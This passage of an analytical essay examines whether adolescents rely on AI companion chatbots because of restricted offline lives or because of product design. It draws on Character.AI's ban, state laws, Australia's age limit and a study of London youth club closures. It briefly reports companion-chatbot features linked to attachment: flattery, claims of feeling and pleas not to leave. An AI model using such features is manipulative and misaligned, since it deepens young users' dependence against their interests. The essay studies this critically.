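School gives adolescents some protection from isolation because they see people their own age every weekday, whatever they do in the evening. Few adults have anything similar, and one who works from home could replace nearly all company with a chatbot. Researchers also can't estimate the effect on adolescents by extending a trend from adults. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that older participants became slightly more dependent on ChatGPT than younger ones.

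The survey figures still allow a rough check on how much loneliness chatbot use could have caused. In Common Sense Media's 2026 figures, 54% of daily AI users were lonely, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used AI. If both groups had started at 33% and use alone had produced the gap, daily use would have had to make 21 of every 67 children who weren't already lonely become so, or nearly a third. No study of adults has found an effect anywhere near that size. Even if adolescents were several times more sensitive than adults, a good part of the gap would still need another explanation.

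Chatbots can't have started the decline in human company. The Association for Psychological Science reports an analysis of recordings from over 2,000 people aged 10 to 94. The number of words they spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, before today's companion apps were popular.

Adolescents who aren't allowed out after school have fewer hours with friends for a chatbot to displace than those who see friends every evening. If displacement were the main danger, they would lose less from heavy use and might gain more from the relief. But their remaining contact with friends is mostly by phone, on the same screen as the chatbot, so even a small loss there could leave them with no company outside school. The closest evidence comes from adults who were free to leave the house. Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to much the same degree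 whether people had few close ties or many.

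## What happened when products were restricted or meeting places changed

Since late 2025, companies and lawmakers have begun to change the chatbots that adolescents confide in. For much of the previous decade, English councils had been closing places where adolescents could meet. These changes are the nearest thing to experiments on the two accounts. If the restriction account is right, adolescents who lose one chatbot should take up another, and their reliance should fall only when their offline lives improve.

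If adolescents move from a restricted chatbot to one that encourages just as much attachment, that fits both the restriction account and the design account. Their behaviour supports the restriction account over the design account only if they move to a plainer chatbot, or if their reliance persists after a rule has changed every product at once.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which faced several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, would first limit these users to two hours a day and then lower the limit. Under-18s can still use the platform to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

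Nobody appears to have published a measurement of teenagers' reliance before and after the ban. Pew found in autumn 2025 that 9% of American teenagers had used Character.AI, which could serve as a baseline if Pew repeated the question. The Digital Wellness Lab surveyed teenagers in November and December 2025, as the ban was taking effect, but had no earlier survey to compare with.

The ban may also have missed many of the people it was meant for. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, calls the platform's age enforcement weak because users can sign up with a false age, and says that, anecdotally, young people still get in. That description dates from before the ban took effect, so the company's new age checks may work better. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported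 questions about those checks the day after the announcement.

A year later, state attorneys general claimed that 2.1 million of the platform's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). This figure doesn't show whether the ban worked. Many of those accounts may be dormant or used only for videos, and a 15-year-old who gave a false age is probably counted as an adult.

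The restrictions took away something some teenagers valued. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, some users accepted the need for age limits but objected to rules that assumed teenagers used companions only for sexual content. One suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. The loss mattered most to people who used chatbots to cope. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who had studied how young people use Character.AI wrote that the ban had also ended young people's playful and creative experiments.

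A teenager who used a chatbot to get through panic attacks might be worse off without it, at least for a while, even if relying on it was bad in the long run. A good evaluation would therefore have to measure distress as well as use, and follow people for longer than a few weeks, since the first days without a habit are probably the hardest.

The closest evidence on where users go comes from forum posts written before the ban. In those posts, more teenagers reported cutting down after Character.AI tightened its filters than reported trying similar sites. The numbers are too small to estimate how many people switch to another product, but they suggest that some people use chatbots less when a product gets worse.

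### What the bankruptcy can show

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, because running the product cost far more than it brought in. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that the business depended on keeping teenagers talking, or of how the ban affected users.

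Character.ai is likely to continue operating. The company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, at more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Dupré identifies the investment firm Octave Advisors as the bidder's backer and reports that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale of users' data. A Delaware court will decide on the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

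Without a buyer, the company would have closed the platform to everyone, including teenagers who had registered as adults. A complete closure would have been a better test than the age limit, because nobody could have avoided it by entering a false birth date. Researchers could have asked former users a few months later whether they had moved to another chatbot, seen more of their friends or done neither.

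### Laws, inquiries and chatbots for teenagers

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to every companion chatbot offered in the state. That makes it a better test in principle than one company's ban, since adolescents can't avoid it by switching apps. But it requires fairly little. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person.

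Someone who chats for 40 minutes each night would never see the reminder that California's law requires every three hours, and a teenager who chatted for seven hours without stopping would see two. The law doesn't prohibit flattery, claims of feeling or pleas not to leave, which are the features that researchers have linked most clearly to longer use or stronger attachment. If reliance in California stayed the same, that would therefore be weak evidence against the idea that product design drives reliance.

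From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year on matters such as how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports will not measure reliance. New York also regulates companion chatbots (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbots and teens' mental health*), but no published study appears to have estimated the effect of either state's law on adolescents' use.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test, monitor and make money from companion chatbots. Such orders lead to a study and do not by themselves change any product. The FTC does not appear to have published findings yet. Its earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years.

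The inquiry could still be useful because companies hold data that outside researchers lack. Character.AI's records could show how many teenagers stopped using the app after November 2025 and how many new "adult" accounts appeared in the same weeks. OpenAI's records could show whether teenagers began having more personal conversations with ChatGPT around then.

More laws may follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age verification and blanket bans and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Differing state laws would burden companies but would let researchers compare adolescents in states with strict and lax rules.

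Companies have also begun making separate versions of their chatbots for teenagers. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). The new version could affect many more adolescents than Character.AI's ban, because far more of them use ChatGPT.

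Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. It failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Such tests check how a chatbot responds to a tester, not how months of use affect teenagers. They do show that a company can announce a safer product that critics still consider unsafe, so researchers can't treat August 2026 as the date ChatGPT's design became safe.

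### Australia's social media limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The rule covers Snapchat, so it also cuts off under-16s from Snapchat's My AI chatbot, but it doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT. No published study appears to have measured whether AI companion use changed as a result.

The limit could raise or lower companion use. Under-16s who used social media to keep in touch with friends have lost another place to meet, so the restriction account predicts that some of them will turn to chatbots, especially if they can't go out. Those who mostly scrolled through videos alone may also take up chatbots as a new pastime, not necessarily because they are lonely. Others may see more of their friends in person because everyone in the group has lost the same app. This would reverse the process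 Twenge described, in which a whole group moves online and meets less.

Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups differ little apart from the rule. They could then check whether AI companion use rose most among 15-year-olds with the least freedom to go out. Gallup's survey included young Australians, but it had no earlier round, and nearly all its respondents were too old for the rule to affect them.

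Australian industry codes also now require some companion apps to adopt specific safeguards, according to Netsafe's *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), which complicates comparisons over time. If companion use fell among all Australian adolescents in 2026, the codes might be the cause, and if it stayed the same, the two changes might have offset each other.

*What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports a Survation poll of 2,087 people aged 13 to 18, of whom 81% thought most people their age would try to get around a ban on social media for under-16s. Still, 65% thought a ban would reduce the time under-16s spend on their phones. Both predictions could be right, because a ban can make a habit less convenient even if most people try to evade it. In the same poll, 39% of the teenagers wanted to ban AI tools for under-16s.

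Jamie Masraff, the chief executive of OnSide, objects that this debate is about what to take away from young people, not what to give them instead. "We can't regulate our way to connection," Masraff writes in *Young people are finding it easier to talk to AI* (2026). The objection is fair about loneliness, since an age limit doesn't give a lonely 14-year-old a friend. But an age limit could reduce reliance on AI companions without reducing loneliness, and that might be worthwhile on its own.

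### Closing youth clubs in London

The best study of what happens when adolescents lose a meeting place is Villa's *The Effects of Youth Clubs on Education and Crime* (2024). Villa used freedom of information requests to map London's youth clubs. Of the 298 open in 2010, 85 had closed by the end of 2019, as part of much larger cuts to English youth services. The clubs were free, and a 2009 survey found that 40% of Londoners aged 11 to 16 went to one at least weekly.

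Clubs tend to be in poorer areas, so comparing places with and without one would mislead. Villa used a method economists call difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. She compared neighbourhoods of about 1,700 people where every club within a 40-minute walk had closed with neighbourhoods where every nearby club had stayed open. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any difference that appears after the closures is their effect.

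The table gives her main estimates. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if closures had no effect.

| What Villa measured | Change after all nearby clubs closed | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in organised after-school activities at least monthly, ages 10–15 | Down 16 percentage points (44%) | 4% |
| Results in national exams at 15–16 | Down 3.5% of a standard deviation | Under 0.1% |
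| Residents aged 10–17 accused of a crime | Up 2 per 1,000 (14%) | Under 0.1% |
| Time spent on homework | Down 32% | 0.7% |
| Time spent on video games | Up 38% | 8% |
| Time spent on social media | Up 12% | 8% |
| Time spent watching television | Up 9% | 8% |

The fall in exam results was about half a grade in one subject, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute. It was much larger, at 12% of a standard deviation, for pupils poor enough to receive free school meals. Children who were younger when their club closed also did worse in exams and offended more.

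Villa did not measure loneliness, time with friends or chatbot use, so her study supports only part of the restriction account: that losing a place to go leads adolescents to spend more time on screens. Her evidence for this is the weakest in the table. The time-use estimates come from a national survey that included few young people in the affected neighbourhoods, and the data end in 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Some of the extra gaming may also have been with friends.

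Still, this is better evidence for that step than most surveys offer, because which clubs closed did not depend on how shy the adolescents were or how strict their parents were. It also fits the possibility that adolescents turn to screens out of boredom rather than loneliness. If a closure in 2015 led to more video gaming, a closure today would probably lead to more use of whatever is now on the phone, including chatbots.

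The study also suggests that a youth club is hard to replace. Living near a park or sports centre did not reduce the harm from a closure, and living near a library reduced it only a little. Where another open club was close by, offending rose by only about 0.1 per 1,000, compared with about 1.7 in the average neighbourhood whose nearest club had closed. This counts against a version of the restriction account in which any open space can replace a club. The youth workers or the cheap organised activities may be what matters.

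The causal claim calls for caution because offending also rose by about 7% among residents aged 35 and over, who don't go to youth clubs, so something else may have been going wrong in the same neighbourhoods. To allow for this, Villa compared teenagers with other age groups in the same places. The rise in youth offending was still about 11%, but the fall in exam results shrank to 2.5% of a standard deviation and became less certain. An effect on schooling and crime seems likely, though it could be somewhat smaller than the headline figures.

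Her map could help test the restriction account directly. A child who was 10 when a club closed in 2019 is about 17 now. Researchers could ask 16- and 17-year-olds from the same neighbourhoods about their friends, loneliness and chatbot use, and see whether those who grew up without a club rely more on chatbots.

### Opening places and giving children more independence

Opening a club may not reverse the effects of closing one, because friendships that the closure broke up may not re-form. Only 34 clubs opened in London between 2010 and 2019, and half of them had closed by the end of that period. Villa found that after clubs opened, exam results improved by 3% to 6% of a standard deviation and youth crime fell by about 30%. She warns that there were too few openings to draw firm conclusions, and exam results had begun to change the year before the clubs opened.

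Other evidence on youth clubs is thin. In *Youth Clubs Toolkit technical report*, Keenan, Mallion and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that could estimate the effect of clubs open to everyone. They found two, both from England: Villa's, which was the stronger, and a smaller evaluation of myplace, a programme that funded youth centres. The reviewers pooled the results and linked youth clubs to 13% less offending, about 6% better engagement with school and 15% better "community connectedness", but they rated the security of the evidence as low.

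Villa did not ask anyone about belonging, so her contribution to the community connectedness figure probably comes from attendance at activities. Attendance is not the opposite of loneliness, because an adolescent can attend a club every week and still feel lonely there.

The *Youth Evidence Base research report* from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, found that young people who take part in youth provision have better short-term health and wellbeing. This is weaker evidence than Villa's because happier and healthier young people may be more likely to join. In the next large study, *The Impact of Youth Clubs Closures on Youth Offending in England*, Villa and Logani (2025) plan to extend the London work to the whole country, but it will not fill the gap either because its outcome is again offending.

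England's national youth strategy, published in December 2025, could provide better evidence. In research for the strategy, DCMS reports that nearly half of young people spend most of their spare time in their bedrooms and that about one in five 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales has no trusted adult outside the family. Young people also named having more recreational and leisure activities among the five things that would most improve their lives. The strategy is only a year old, which is too new to expect measurable effects on loneliness, let alone on chatbot use.

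The government could make an evaluation much easier by choosing at random which of several equally needy areas get a new club first. Researchers could then survey adolescents in all the areas before and after the first clubs open, asking about loneliness, friends and reliance on chatbots. Comparing early and late areas would show the clubs' effect, and every area would still get a club eventually.

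Children need permission to go out as well as places to meet. Let Grow promotes school projects in which children do something new on their own, such as going to a shop or cooking a meal, with their parents' agreement. A project like this could change parents' rules for a whole class at once, so that children who are allowed out have friends to meet. No evaluation of an independence programme appears to have measured AI companion use. The simplest test would assign the project to some schools at random, but it would need to involve teenagers to be relevant to chatbots, and most such tasks suit younger children.

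In Survation's poll, 44% of girls and 23% of boys did not feel safe walking on the street on their own, so a girl whose parents let her go out after dark may still stay at home with her phone. A programme that changed only parents' rules might therefore do more for boys, and an evaluation should report results for girls and boys separately.

### An invented example: what "mainly" means

Even good measurements would not settle whether restriction or product design is the "main" reason adolescents rely on chatbots. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 adolescents have little freedom and nowhere to meet. With today's products, 4% of the 800 unrestricted adolescents (32) and 12% of the 200 restricted ones (24) become reliant, for a total of 56.

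If a safer design cut both rates by three quarters, to 1% for unrestricted adolescents and 3% for restricted ones, 14 of the 1,000 would rely on a chatbot. If restriction ended instead and the products stayed the same, everyone would have the 4% rate and 40 would rely on one. The table also shows what would happen if 600 of the 1,000 were restricted.

| Adolescents reliant, out of 1,000 | 200 restricted | 600 restricted |
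|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 56 | 88 |
| Safer design | 14 (75% fewer) | 22 (75% fewer) |
| Restriction ends | 40 (29% fewer) | 40 (55% fewer) |
| Both changes | 10 (82% fewer) | 10 (89% fewer) |

With 200 adolescents restricted, design appears to explain 75% of reliance and restriction 29%. These shares add up to 104% because the causes interact, as in the earlier example of lonely users and a sticky chatbot. Twelve adolescents would avoid reliance with either change alone, so they count towards both shares.

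People often use "mainly" to mean "more than half". With 600 adolescents restricted, both causes meet that definition, since a safer design would prevent 75% of cases and ending restriction would prevent 55%. So even if most reliance would disappear if adolescents had more freedom, design wouldn't necessarily matter less.

The share of cases that restriction explains also depends on how common restriction is. An individual's risk is the same in both columns of the table, and being restricted triples it, but restriction accounts for 29% of cases in one population and 55% in the other. A researcher studying a country where teenagers roam freely and another studying a country where they are confined could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the importance of restriction, and both could be right about the country they studied.

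How much of the reliance restriction explains also depends on which adolescents within the population are counted. In the first column, 24 restricted adolescents become reliant. With more freedom, only 8 of them would have, at the 4% rate, so restriction explains the other 16 cases, or two thirds of the reliance in this group. It explains none of the reliance among the other 800 adolescents. A youth worker who meets mostly confined teenagers could reasonably see restriction as a main cause, while it would look minor in a survey of all teenagers.

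The example also assumes that each change works completely, which no real policy does. A programme that ended restriction for half of the 200 restricted adolescents would prevent 8 cases, or 14%. Some adolescents would also get around age limits and redesigns. If half of those whom a safer design would protect gave a false age or moved to a chatbot with the old design, the safer design would prevent 38% of cases instead of 75%. That is still more than ending restriction would prevent if 200 adolescents were restricted, but less than if 600 were.
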